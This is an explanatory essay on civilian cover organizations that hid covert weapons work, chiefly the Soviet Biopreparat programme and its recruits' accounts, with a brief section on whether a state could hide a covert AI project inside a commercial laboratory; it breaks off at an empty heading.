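# Civilian cover organizations that hire openly for covert weapons work, and whether a secret AI project could do the same

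## What a civilian cover organization is and what it hides from its staff

A civilian cover organization has a real or claimed civilian purpose but also hides secret work. It may be a state drug-making agency, a university institute or a private company, and it recruits much as legitimate organizations of the same kind do. Several states have used such organizations for weapons work that a treaty forbade, or for operations they wanted to be able to disown. The largest known case is Biopreparat, a Soviet agency that developed biological weapons under the name of a pharmaceutical enterprise. Other cases involve universities and institutes in Iran, laboratories in Pakistan, and private companies in South Africa and Russia. Some employees knew exactly what the work was for, while others knew part of it or nothing at all. A government could try to hide an AI project inside a commercial laboratory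 in much the same way.

### Cover, concealment and front companies

In 1976 a Senate committee that had investigated U.S. intelligence agencies published a glossary of intelligence terms. It defines cover as "a protective guise used by a person, organization, or installation" to hide its true sponsor and affiliation. It defines concealment more narrowly, as protection from observation only.

A cover organization differs from a secret laboratory that makes no pretence of being civilian. At Los Alamos, the wartime site in New Mexico where American scientists designed the first atomic bombs, the army hid the place, but the scientists inside knew they were building a bomb. Outsiders can find a cover organization's building, visit parts of it and apply for a job there. The organization gives them and many of its own staff the same cover story, which is a false or partial explanation of the work.

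A front company is a cover organization in the form of a private firm. Some front companies only buy goods. They need a director, a bank account and a letterhead, and they employ hardly anyone, so they deceive sellers rather than staff. In the Senate committee's glossary, "notionals" exist only on paper, and "proprietaries" are private-looking firms that an intelligence service controls but that can do real business. The question of what employees know matters only for proprietaries and comparable state institutes, where hundreds or thousands of people work.

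Real business also makes the cover stronger. Intelligence officers use the term "backstopping" for preparing evidence in advance to satisfy anyone who checks a cover. Biopreparat did genuine pharmaceutical and biotechnological research, which helped to cover the weapons work, according to *Russia Biological Overview*, a country profile by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

### Three things to hide: existence, purpose and task

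An organization can hide its existence, its purpose, or what an employee's task contributes to. It can hide any one of these without hiding the others.

Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of code machines, is a clear example, although it made no weapons. Miller (2020) revealed in the Washington Post article *The intelligence coup of the century* that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the firm. The article, which also ran in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, draws on a classified CIA history and a parallel German account. The company operated openly, with a sign on its roof near Zug and customers in more than 120 countries. The owners hid its purpose, which from 1970 was to sell many of those customers machines whose codes American and German analysts could break. They also hid from most employees what their work was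 really for. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman who did not know that the equipment was rigged.

Managers hide the meaning of a task mainly through compartmentalization, the practice of giving each person only the information needed for his or her own work. They formalize this with clearances, which are official permissions to know secrets of a given level. Compartmentalization does not always require lying, since a supervisor can tell a technician only true things about a sample and leave out where the results go. A false purpose is harder to maintain because someone has to supply the story and then keep producing work that fits it.

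### Witting, partly witting and unwitting staff

Intelligence officers call a person "witting" if they know the true purpose of the work and "unwitting" if they don't. A partly witting person knows or suspects part of it.

The middle category includes people in quite different positions. A superior may have told one scientist that the work is military but purely defensive, which may quiet that scientist's doubts for years. Another has been told nothing but has privately concluded from locked doors and odd purchases that the civilian explanation is wrong. Someone trying to detect a hidden programme would much rather meet the second scientist.

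Seniority is a poor guide to who knows about the covert work. When the two agencies bought Crypto AG, they set up a new board of directors, and only one member knew of the CIA's involvement. By the mid-1970s the firm had more than 250 employees. The Daily Herald article describes hundreds of unwitting staff over the life of the operation, some of whom came to suspect that the company was cooperating with Western intelligence. NTI reports that compartmentalization hid the full scale of the Soviet biological programme even from senior officials of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee.

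People also move between the categories. A recruit can arrive unwitting, then receive a clearance two years later and learn about the covert work, or work it out without one. A claim that "most staff did not know" therefore needs a date. It also needs caution, because nearly all testimony about suspicion was given after the exposure, when hindsight makes old oddities look like clues. Former employees who fear blame, however, have a motive to remember suspecting nothing.

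### What the two treaties forbid

Most of the weapons programmes at issue hid their purpose because of one of two treaties or the foreign attention it brought. Parties to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, according to a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention*). The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only their use. The convention entered into force in March 1975 and now has 189 parties; the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and ratified it in 1975. Each party must also prevent forbidden work anywhere on its territory or under its control, so a weapons programme moved into a civilian agency or a private firm is still unlawful, though harder to find. A state that suspects a breach may ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union held a veto there.

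The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by UNODA, allows states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 to keep their weapons. All other parties promise not to manufacture or otherwise acquire any, and they accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency on the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Iran is one of these other parties, but its members of parliament were debating withdrawal in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

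Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its laboratories did not violate it by working on a bomb. *Crunch nuclear proliferation meeting at UN amid raging global wars* (Bottollier-Depois, 2026) lists Pakistan, Israel and India as the notable exceptions to membership. But the treaty's parties may not supply a country such as Pakistan with specialized equipment for processing nuclear material unless the material comes under safeguards. A Pakistani buyer therefore had good reason to hide the purpose of an order.

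Both treaties allow peaceful research, and much of the knowledge and equipment involved is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. *Bioweapons from Russia*, a 1999 article in Issues in Science and Technology by the arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker, explains that offensive and defensive biological research differ largely in intent. An inspector can therefore see every room of an institute, its staff and its equipment, and still miss a violation.

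### Why a state would hire openly, and what it costs

The most obvious reason for a weapons program to hire through a civilian organization is the number of people it needs. Tucker gives Biopreparat some 40,000 employees and NTI gives 30,000 to 40,000; both put the number of scientists and engineers at about 9,000. No government has that many trained biologists already sworn to secrecy, so it has to recruit them from universities and other employers. Young scientists want a degree, colleagues, a salary and a job title they can tell their families, and a civilian institute can offer all of these without revealing its weapons work.

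Civilian status also makes it easier to obtain equipment. In 1997 United Nations weapons inspectors found a document about Iraq's negotiations with a Russian delegation to buy a large fermentation vessel. Iraq said the vessel was for making animal feed, but it had used a similar feed plant to produce biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War, according to Issues in Science and Technology. An institute that passes as peaceful can also ask for help under weapons treaties. In Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful nuclear uses, and the Biological Weapons Convention has a similar article.

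Biopreparat's civilian identity also let the programme take up genetic engineering and deal with Western scientists without arousing much suspicion, according to Ken Alibek, a former first deputy director who defected to the United States in 1992. If suspicion does arise, the government can show visitors a civilian laboratory. When foreign experts visited suspected sites in the early 1990s, Soviet authorities denied any breach, even though an earlier defector had already described the programme to the British.

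The first drawback of a civilian cover is that it makes staff harder to screen. A closed military site can choose people the authorities already trust and investigate them before they learn anything. An employer that wants to pass as ordinary would look strange if it questioned every applicant the way a counter-intelligence officer would. It can hire first and vet later, telling the secret to a few people as they prove reliable, but the rest of the staff are already in the building and can notice a delivery that fits no project or a colleague who never publishes. Employees who don't know the secret also don't know what to keep quiet about, and may mention a revealing detail to a foreign visitor out of professional pride.

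It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Staff who do not know a programme's purpose can let slip a clue, but they cannot reveal the purpose itself. The two people who did most to expose Biopreparat, Alibek and Vladimir Pasechnik (who defected to Britain in 1989), were senior scientists who knew what the work was for. Crypto AG operated for decades with hundreds of employees who did not know its secret. These cases suggest that the few people who know the secret are more dangerous to a programme than the many who do not. But two cases are weak evidence, and a defector leaves a far clearer trace in the record than a puzzled technician whose remark made an analyst suspicious.

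### The possible parallel in AI

Frontier AI laboratories develop the most capable AI models. They depend on compute, the computing power needed to train and run these models, which comes mostly from specialized chips. Some people concerned about the risks have called for international agreements to limit AI development. Any such agreement would need verification, which means ways for each party to check that the others comply. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, Baker (2023) judged from nuclear precedents that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI development that uses thousands of chips would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. A covert AI project is one that a state or company hides from other states or from inspectors, usually in breach of such an agreement. Like a weapons programme, it would need scarce specialists, many of whom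 already work for commercial laboratories that hire openly.

### What the evidence can show

Memoirs and interviews are the only sources for what a recruiter said in the first week and when the listener stopped believing it. But they were produced afterwards, by people with reputations to protect. Much of what outsiders know about Biopreparat comes from Alibek's debriefing, and NTI notes that outside experts have challenged at least one of his historical claims, about the Soviet use of a disease against German troops in 1942.

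Archives and seized documents are better for establishing who reported to whom, which institute received money and what an order required. They seldom record what a junior employee believed. Someone has usually selected the material, too. The source who gave reporters the secret histories of Crypto AG let them read everything but insisted that they publish only excerpts. The histories came from the agencies that ran the operation and predictably present it as a triumph.

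Intelligence files show what outsiders suspected and how early, but the estimates in them can be too high or too low. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* recounts that after the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" scares, critics faulted American estimates of Soviet forces as too high, and that by 1974 another critic was attacking them as far too low. British and American agencies clearly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. They had long suspected that it existed, but they learned its size only when Pasechnik described it.

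Researchers can use mathematical models of secrecy to calculate how long a secret should last, given how many people know it and the rate at which each person leaks. That rate has to come from real cases. The cases closest to a modern AI laboratory are technology companies, where the evidence comes from leaks and court testimony and often includes dated messages. But most of those companies were hiding a product or a commercial embarrassment, and their staff risked a lawsuit, whereas a Soviet biologist risked prison.

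All these kinds of evidence cover only programmes that somebody exposed. Everard quotes a remark by Amrom Katz, an American reconnaissance expert: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." A count of known cases will therefore make covers look more fragile, and employees more observant, than they are. If the CIA's internal history had never reached a reporter, Crypto AG would probably still pass for a Swiss engineering firm with some old rumours about it. But this gap in the evidence does not prove that other programmes exist. Katz's remark opens a chapter about the early 1980s, when public accusations of Soviet cheating on arms agreements were multiplying, and anyone who treats a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment can maintain such an accusation indefinitely.

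## Archives and histories: how Biopreparat worked inside a civilian industry

At the end of 1971, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a huge expansion of the country's biological weapons programme, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention the following April. Milton Leitenberg, an arms-control researcher at the University of Maryland, had written the most detailed history of the programme in 2012 with the microbiologist Raymond Zilinskas. *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Rimmington, 2021) was the first academic study of Biopreparat alone.

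The army had run a biological weapons programme in closed military institutes since 1928, but it was short of geneticists. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics, and in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives much of the credit for the new programme to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist at the Academy of Sciences who advised the Politburo. Several former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and used the work on them to win influence and research money. If they were right, one of the programme's founders valued for its own sake the civilian biotechnology that the generals wanted as cover, which may help explain why so much of it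 was real.

### Two edicts and an order

In a secret 1971 edict, Zilinskas writes, the Soviet leadership gave biotechnology high priority for military purposes and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. A second edict, in 1974, set up a national programme to apply biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. From then on, a new microbiology institute or a large order for fermentation equipment needed no special explanation.

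On 24 April 1974 the Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry (Glavmikrobioprom), a civilian body under the Council of Ministers, issued the order creating the All-Union Science Production Association Biopreparat. In June Biopreparat took over several existing factories. Two of them, at Berdsk near Novosibirsk and Omutninsk in the Kirov region, originated in decisions made in the late 1950s. They made ordinary microbiological products, but the planners had intended them to switch to biological weapons in wartime. A Defence Ministry technical bureau had kept the military sections of such plants ready. Most of the bureau's key staff also moved to Biopreparat in 1974, so the agency started with a core of people who already knew about the secret weapons work.

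Writers disagree about whether Biopreparat dates from 1973 or 1974, mainly because they date different acts. The Federation of American Scientists' reference page, *Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry*, gives 1973 and refers to a decree of the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers. *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993), which contains the first interview with the defector Vladimir Pasechnik, also gives 1973. The order of April 1974 legally established the agency.

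### Civilian on paper, military in practice

On paper, Biopreparat answered to Glavmikrobioprom, which the government later renamed the Ministry of Medical and Microbiological Industry. "Pharmaceutical ministry" is a simplification of both names. Urban puts the agency under the Ministry of Health, which is probably a mistake. That ministry had its own role in the weapons programme, through a network of plague-control institutes. An organization chart for about 1986 shows this role, in a slide presentation by CISSM (2013), Leitenberg's research centre at Maryland, on the Leitenberg and Zilinskas book.

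In practice the Defence Ministry paid for Biopreparat, and the agency's head held the rank of lieutenant general, according to FAS. Biopreparat reported to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, which the military leadership had created to replace an older directorate and run the new programme. Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor, headed the 15th Directorate until 1985. From 1975 he also sat on a council for molecular biology and genetics attached to Glavmikrobioprom, alongside representatives of the Academy of Sciences and the health and agriculture ministries. A general could therefore help steer a civilian agency through what looked like an ordinary science committee. The Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw all Soviet weapons projects, supervised the work from the construction of buildings to the finished weapon.

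A visitor touring the laboratories would have seen none of this. The agency's budget and its director's service record would have revealed far more, so someone checking a suspicious organization today might do well to ask for those first.

Two KGB departments in each institute controlled security, records and all communications, according to CISSM. The institutes used post office box numbers as addresses. Officials wrote of "special problems" instead of biological weapons, even in top-level party papers. A clerk handling the letters, or a party official who glimpsed an agenda, would have learned very little.

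### A cover that made real medicines

Biopreparat's civilian business grew after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. By 1988 the agency had about 40 facilities in 15 cities and controlled the country's production of vaccines, antibiotics and other essential medicines. Its managers ran a real industry, and several Western pharmaceutical companies negotiated with them. One of the companies' main contacts was Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director in 1988.

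Estimates of the civilian share differ widely. CISSM puts it at 15 per cent of the institutes' work, done partly so that there was something to tell the local population. According to FAS's *Biopreparat*, the staff divided roughly evenly between developing weapons and working on "cures and antidotes". These estimates may conflict less than they seem to, because an antidote to a biological weapon is a defensive military product, which Leitenberg and Zilinskas would be unlikely to count as civilian work. The share must also have varied greatly between a research institute and an antibiotics factory, and between 1975 and 1988.

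Some plants did no weapons work in peacetime but could quickly start producing weapons if war was imminent. Alibek (1998) described these "mobilization capacities", which had other peacetime work, to a congressional committee in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight of them. Employees there had little to notice beyond some idle equipment and an occasional test of readiness.

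Alibek also described how the agency deliberately built one cover story. The World Health Organization allowed only two places to keep smallpox virus, one in Atlanta and the other at a Moscow institute that took no part in weapons research. In the late 1980s Alibek oversaw a plan to move the Soviet collection to Vector, Biopreparat's virus institute in Siberia, which was already doing weapons research on smallpox. After the transfer, Vector had an internationally recognized reason to possess the virus.

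### How many people worked there

Published staff numbers range from 25,000 to 60,000, largely because some writers count only Biopreparat and others count the whole Soviet programme, including the military institutes and the parts run by the agriculture and health ministries. Members of Congress gave the highest figure, 60,000 people at more than 50 sites, in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing *Assessing the Biological Weapons Threat* (2014).

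| Number of people | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Biopreparat in the 1980s | Urban |
| About 32,000 | Biopreparat while Alibek was first deputy director (40 facilities) | Alibek |
| 30,000 to 40,000 | Biopreparat, including design offices and dual-use factories | Rimmington |
| 25,000 to 32,000, plus about 10,000 | A network of 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes, then the Defence Ministry's own laboratories | FAS |
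| Over 60,000 | The whole programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s | Alibek |

Alibek was in the best position to know the size of Biopreparat. The higher total for the whole programme is less certain, because it includes military institutes that no outsider has been able to check. The site counts are also hard to reconcile. Leitenberg gives 40 to 50 research and production facilities for the entire programme, while Alibek gives 40 for Biopreparat alone.

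These figures all include people who were not weapons scientists. FAS cites an estimate that only 1,000 to 2,000 of the roughly 9,000 scientists were experts on deadly pathogens. The authorities officially told even fewer people that the work was offensive. At Vector, according to CISSM, 30 of the 4,200 staff (under 1%) held the "F clearance" that gave access to this information. That count leaves out anyone who had worked it out without the clearance.

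### Suspicion without proof

In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed people in Sverdlovsk, close to a military biological facility, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The CIA believed the facility had released the anthrax by accident. It asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to examine the evidence. He was sceptical, partly because the agency's sources were mostly passing on second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, according to the National Security Archive, an American research group that publishes declassified documents. The CIA turned out to be right about the release. But the facility belonged to the Defence Ministry, so even firm proof in 1979 would not have led anyone to Biopreparat.

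American officials also weakened their own case. The Defense Intelligence Agency's 1980s booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* correctly accused Moscow of keeping an offensive programme in breach of the convention, but it also said the Soviet Union was supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the Soviet Union had never produced the fungal toxins at the centre of that charge, as CISSM notes. Readers who doubted the claim about Asia had a reason to doubt the claim about the offensive programme too.

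The Carter and Reagan administrations formally protested about Sverdlovsk six or seven times. The Soviet foreign ministry replied that the Americans were harming the convention and destroying détente.

### Pasechnik's defection

Vladimir Pasechnik directed the Institute of Highly Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad, one of the agency's main research institutes. He defected during a business trip to Britain and later told Urban that he did it out of disgust with the work. The cover helped him defect, because his position in a supposedly civilian organization gave him a plausible reason to travel to the West.

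Sources differ on the month. Zilinskas mentions March 1989 in passing, but his co-author Leitenberg gives late October. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman 2010), which draws on internal Soviet papers, also gives late October. That date fits those papers better, because in December 1989 Soviet officials were discussing what to tell foreigners about Sverdlovsk.

British officials at first treated Pasechnik's account with caution because the West knew so little about him, according to The Guardian (2001). FAS reports that he described a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. The two governments chose to raise it privately, and their ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. Leitenberg's statement to Congress dates the protest to mid-March, but Hoffman found a Soviet official's notes of the meeting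 and a letter to Gorbachev, dated 15 May, about the programme.

Hoffman's documents come from the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member, and record an argument inside the government. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed exchanging some information with the United States. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict every earlier Soviet denial, and the foreign ministry backed down. After the ambassadors' protest, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent Gorbachev a selective account of the programme's history. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to one another, including to Gorbachev.

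Some officials outside the programme were not fooled. Biopreparat helped write a reply to the protest, and Alibek took it to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. According to CISSM, Karpov answered, "I know who you are, and I know what you do," and added that nothing in the document was true. The government still kept up the denials. When Margaret Thatcher raised the subject in June 1990, Gorbachev said that the country apparently had facilities in this field, "but not quite in this direction", as quoted in slides at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011). On 1 August, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze gave the American secretary of state a flat denial from prepared notes.

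### The visits of January 1991

After long negotiations, British and American experts toured four of Biopreparat's weapons sites in January 1991, the first visits by foreigners. Their hosts had removed equipment from laboratories and cleaned and sterilized the production tanks, and answered questions with denials and evasions. Alibek later confirmed that the Soviets had covered up the evidence as best they could.

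Despite the preparations, the visitors left even more suspicious, Hoffman writes. Although the hosts could empty a room, they could not remove the tanks, which seemed to the visitors suited to making hazardous material in large quantities.

These visits do not show that inspectors can generally see through a well-prepared civilian cover. The inspectors came more than a year after Pasechnik began talking, and they already had some idea of which institutes mattered and what each one did. Nobody knows what a team without a defector's help would have concluded at the same four sites. The inspectors also saw only Biopreparat. The Defence Ministry kept its own institutes closed to them, both then and during a second series of visits to Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994.

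### Yeltsin's admission and the denials that followed

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted in early 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. Leitenberg says the United States forced the admission. On 11 April Yeltsin decreed an end to the work. Alibek left for the United States that autumn, when the programme's existence was no longer in dispute. His main contribution was to confirm that Pasechnik, who had defected earlier, had told the truth, and to add detail from a more senior position.

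Yet some managers kept to the cover story after their own president had abandoned it. In December 1992 Urban visited Pasechnik's old institute with a film crew. The new director, Yevgeny Sventitsky, said the institute had never had any direct contact with making biological weapons. When Urban replied that officials in Moscow had already confirmed its role, the managers still would not concede it. Another scientist whispered to Urban not to believe the director. The foreign ministry got similar denials. Its deputy minister, Grigory Berdennikov, said of the people at Biopreparat, "When we speak to those people they say 'no'."

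The British and American foreign ministers wrote to Moscow in August 1992 that parts of the programme seemed to be continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge. Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the officers who ran it but never did. After Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, the Russian government withdrew the admission, and it has since maintained that the Soviet Union did only defensive research.

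### What the histories rest on

Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former weapons scientists and dozens of other people over roughly ten years, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, FAS's review of their book. The scientists could describe their own institutes with authority, but they were often repeating what military colleagues had let slip when they described decisions at the top. Pasechnik, for example, was an important source on the memorandum in which Ovchinnikov is supposed to have proposed the programme, but he had never read it and knew its contents only from friends at the Academy. No interviewee had a high enough clearance to know how the army meant to use the weapons.

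Rimmington draws on documents in Russian archives, business correspondence and recently released memoirs. Such papers seldom show what a facility was for, since an order transferring a chemical factory reads much the same whether or not the factory has a wartime role. Katayev's papers are more explicit. One of his notes records that Yuri Kalinin, who ran the pharmaceutical enterprise Biopreparat, told a Politburo commission in July 1989 that biological weapons were the poor man's atom bomb. But Katayev's papers also include Zaikov's letter, and a historian who relied on it alone would have repeated a false account written for Gorbachev.

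The Defence Ministry's files remain closed, and Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the former programme. Zilinskas points out that defectors and memoirists have described only the ostensibly civilian part, and that the military part remains largely unknown. Biopreparat employed more than half of the programme's people, so it would probably have produced more of the defectors even if it had kept its secrets as well as the military sites did. The imbalance therefore does not by itself show that a civilian cover leaks more than a closed military site, although Biopreparat's directors could travel, and its scientists met foreigners and later published memoirs.

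## Memoirs and interviews: what Biopreparat's recruits were told

Ken Alibek, Vladimir Pasechnik, Sergei Popov and Igor Domaradskij all joined the Soviet programme in the 1970s, rose to senior posts and later described their recruitment. Alibek joined as a young army doctor. The other three had civilian careers, and each heard a different explanation of the work, or none.

### A ten-minute interview in Tomsk

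In April 1975 Alibek was two months from graduating in military medicine at Tomsk, in Siberia. A man in civilian clothes arrived from Moscow and asked to meet students who had specialized in epidemiology and infectious diseases. *Biohazard*, Alibek's memoir (Alibek and Handelman 1999), suggests that their teachers had given him the names. He met each student alone, and Alibek learned only later that the visitor was a colonel from Biopreparat's personnel division.

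The colonel said that Alibek had excellent recommendations and asked whether he enjoyed research. The colonel said he worked for an organization attached to the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, and could say only that the job had "something to do with biological defense". He gave Alibek a set of forms and told him not to mention the conversation to friends, teachers or even his parents. The meeting took less than ten minutes.

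Alibek assumed at once that he was not hearing the whole truth. He writes that people who grew up in the Soviet Union were always alert to the gap between what officials said and what they meant. But he was 25 and too flattered to care. He took it for granted that the job would be in Moscow.

The authorities then checked the candidates' families for signs of subversion. On graduation day an officer announced that Alibek had been assigned to the Council of Ministers, and four classmates got the same assignment. A few days later Alibek received a letter sending him to a numbered post office box, which belonged to the plant at Omutninsk that officially made pesticides. Some of the other students had already guessed that the five were going to secret biological facilities. One cheerfully told Alibek that nobody lasted more than a couple of years in those programmes.

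The army had trained these men, could order them to a posting, and approached them in private, so this was not open hiring. A civilian employer that advertises for staff can do none of these things. Alibek's account is more useful as a record of what one recruit heard, and in what order.

### What the KGB said about the treaty

Ten or fifteen young officers arrived at Omutninsk that summer. They received a list of rules and signed a pledge never to reveal what they heard or did there. KGB instructors then gave them more forms, which described the work as top-secret research in biotechnology and biochemistry for defensive purposes. After that, each officer met privately with a man from the KGB.

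The KGB man told Alibek that this was not normal work. He said that the Soviet Union and the United States had both signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but "we believe that the Americans are lying". Alibek replied, sincerely, that he believed so too. The session took five minutes, and no official ever raised an ethical question with him again.

An educated recruit would probably have learned of the treaty eventually. By mentioning it first, the KGB could give him a reason to disregard it, and by then Alibek had already signed the pledge. In his account, the officer never said that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty. Alibek concluded that himself, reasoning that his country could survive only by matching American duplicity.

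The officer may well have believed what he said. President Nixon had publicly ended the American programme in 1969, but many Soviet officials thought it had continued in secret. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports Leitenberg and Zilinskas's view that this false belief seems to have led the Soviet Union to produce more of its anthrax weapon. Alibek held the belief for 16 years, even as first deputy director. In Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, an interview for American television, he says he gave it up only in 1991, when he toured the abandoned American facilities.

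By then some officers were required to support the story. The general in charge of the military side threatened to dismiss his subordinates in the touring party if they found no evidence of an American programme. Alibek reported that there was none, and resigned from the army within a few weeks.

### Doubts at Omutninsk

The recruits argued about the work over drinks in the town's only restaurant. Some were proud to be part of a state secret, while others hated the idea of turning diseases into weapons. Vladimir Rumyantsev, who had come with Alibek from Tomsk, grew depressed and lay on his bed for hours with a bottle of vodka. He once said to Alibek, "Kan, we're doctors! How can we do this?"

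Alibek was asking himself the same thing, but he also liked the laboratory more than anything he had done before. The training did not force him to decide, because it began with harmless microorganisms and ordinary techniques that a maker of vaccines or pesticides would also need to learn. He writes that he knew his results could be used to kill people and could not reconcile this with the pleasure he took in research.

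After about four months he tried to get out. He travelled five hours by train to post a letter where he thought the KGB was less likely to open it. The letter asked his father, a wounded war veteran, to write to the defence minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, and request that the army reassign his son. The father was thrilled to get a warm reply from Grechko, who wrote that the son was doing very important work and that the country could not spare him.

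Alibek felt trapped, but soon he began to feel proud, because the minister apparently thought him irreplaceable. Nobody in the group left the programme. Within a year or so Alibek and Rumyantsev were building a new laboratory together at Berdsk in Siberia.

### Pasechnik and his institute

Pasechnik was a civilian physicist and biologist of about 37 when the state offered him his own institute. He told Urban that the offer came in 1975, that nobody ever directly explained why the institute existed, and that he learned the programme's aims later from top-secret papers. He also said he did not know the work broke an international treaty until after he defected in 1989.

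Pasechnik's obituaries add details that are not quite consistent. Wright (2001), in the Guardian obituary *Vladimir Pasechnik*, writes that the Defence Ministry made the offer in 1974. Pasechnik would have an unlimited budget and could recruit 400 of the best scientists, supposedly so that Soviet microbiology could compete with the West. He understood the real purpose only once the laboratory was running. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* describes the 1974 offer in almost identical words, so it is not an independent source.

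According to The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001), Pasechnik became suspicious when the authorities posted military biological warfare officers to the institute. He carried on at first because he thought the Soviet Union had to keep up with the United States. When he could no longer believe that, he tried to move the institute towards medicine. He wanted to test a new compound as a cancer drug, but the authorities refused and put the compound to military use.

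Pasechnik could have learned the truth from both the papers and the officers. His statement about the treaty is much harder to accept. The KGB explained the treaty to Alibek when he was a newly arrived lieutenant, and it would be odd if the director of a major institute had heard nothing about it for 14 years. Pasechnik may have meant that he knew of the treaty but not that his own work violated it. Even this is doubtful, because he told Urban that Biopreparat's council had discussed using disease for sabotage in undeclared wars, which nobody could call defence. Some of the confusion may be the fault of the journalists, who disagree even on how his father died.

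The hiring of the 400 scientists is the closest these accounts come to describing ordinary civilian recruitment. If Pasechnik believed in the civilian purpose while he was hiring, he could have given candidates the cover story in good faith, and sharp questions would not have caught him in a lie. Urban writes that Pasechnik had to fight the bureaucracy for staff, equipment and buildings until 1980, so he may have hired many people before he knew the truth. But none of the accounts records what any of the 400 heard at interview. Later, at least, many of his colleagues had no illusions about the work. He recalled them saying that the job was highly paid and they had no reason to change it.

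Pasechnik stayed for years after he understood what he was part of. He told Urban that he had felt disgust and had also wanted to help stop the programme. Alibek remembered him as a sad man of 51 who wondered what he had accomplished and dreaded compulsory retirement at 55. Alibek is not a neutral witness to Pasechnik's motives, because he had approved the trip to France from which Pasechnik never returned and nearly took the blame for it.

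### Popov and the science at Vector

Popov, a biochemist, got his job at the new virus institute Vector through someone he knew. Lev Sandakhchiev, who was about to run Vector, had taught Popov's wife and was eager to hire him. Popov says he had no idea which programmes the institute had decided to pursue. He gave this account to the Journal of Homeland Security in November 2000, in an interview that the blogger jbmoore61 (2008) reposted as *Interview with Serguei Popov*.

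Lieberman (2004), a US senator, attached the same interview to *Testimony of The Honorable Joseph Lieberman*. In it Popov recalls that by 1976 he headed a department that eventually had 50 to 60 people. They were learning to make artificial genes, then a new and exciting field. He remembers a sense of freedom and discovery at Vector, because Sandakhchiev was a pure scientist who had never worked on weapons. In 1986 Popov moved to Obolensk, an institute near Moscow run by people who had worked on weapons, and he found it much more depressing. So for ten years, Vector largely gave him what had attracted him there.

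Popov said he realized that he was working on weapons "both gradually and immediately". Newcomers could tell that something was going on, but nobody explained the precise purpose. "You sign papers, and you commit yourself," he said, describing how people became involved step by step until there was no way back.

Popov's superiors always told him that the United States had an offensive programme, and he says he had no doubts about it. But in the same interview he says that a visit to England in 1979 made him suspect the Americans had no such programme. He kept working for the Soviet programme for another 13 years. He left in 1992, when the KGB was losing control, he had no money for food, and British friends found him research funding. He gives poverty and opportunity as his reasons, and does not claim to have left in protest.

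### Domaradskij, who helped design the programme

Domaradskij helped to plan the weapons work, so he did not have to see through a cover story. He had spent 23 years in the Soviet network of anti-plague institutes. While he was running the one at Rostov, Moscow ordered it to turn from basic research to biological defence. He developed a plague vaccine there using a technique that could also be used to make weapons. The authorities later transferred him, and he became deputy director of the interagency council that set the programme's scientific aims. Much of the science stayed the same as he moved from fighting plague to defending against it as a weapon, and then to making it one.

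*Return to Obolensk*, a chapter that the bookseller Powell's has put online, describes a visit to Domaradskij by Wendy Orent, the American writer who worked with him on the English version of his memoirs. He told her he had joined for the chance to "do science". He and the council's chairman, the virologist Viktor Zhdanov, thought of themselves as making "strains, not weapons", because other people turned the strains into weapons. This division of labour meant he could know the programme's purpose and still feel that his own part was only research.

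In his memoir he wrote that he began to consider the moral implications of his work while skiing in the woods near Obolensk. When Orent asked about this, he said the thoughts had never kept him awake. When she asked what he would do differently, he said he would have run his laboratory the way Sandakhchiev ran Vector. He did eventually condemn the programme, in a memoir he published privately in Russia, where he stayed. He told Orent that a plaque in the town hall of nearby Serpukhov still honoured him for improving animal vaccines. He had done no such work, and the vaccines were part of Obolensk's cover story.

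### Who knew what

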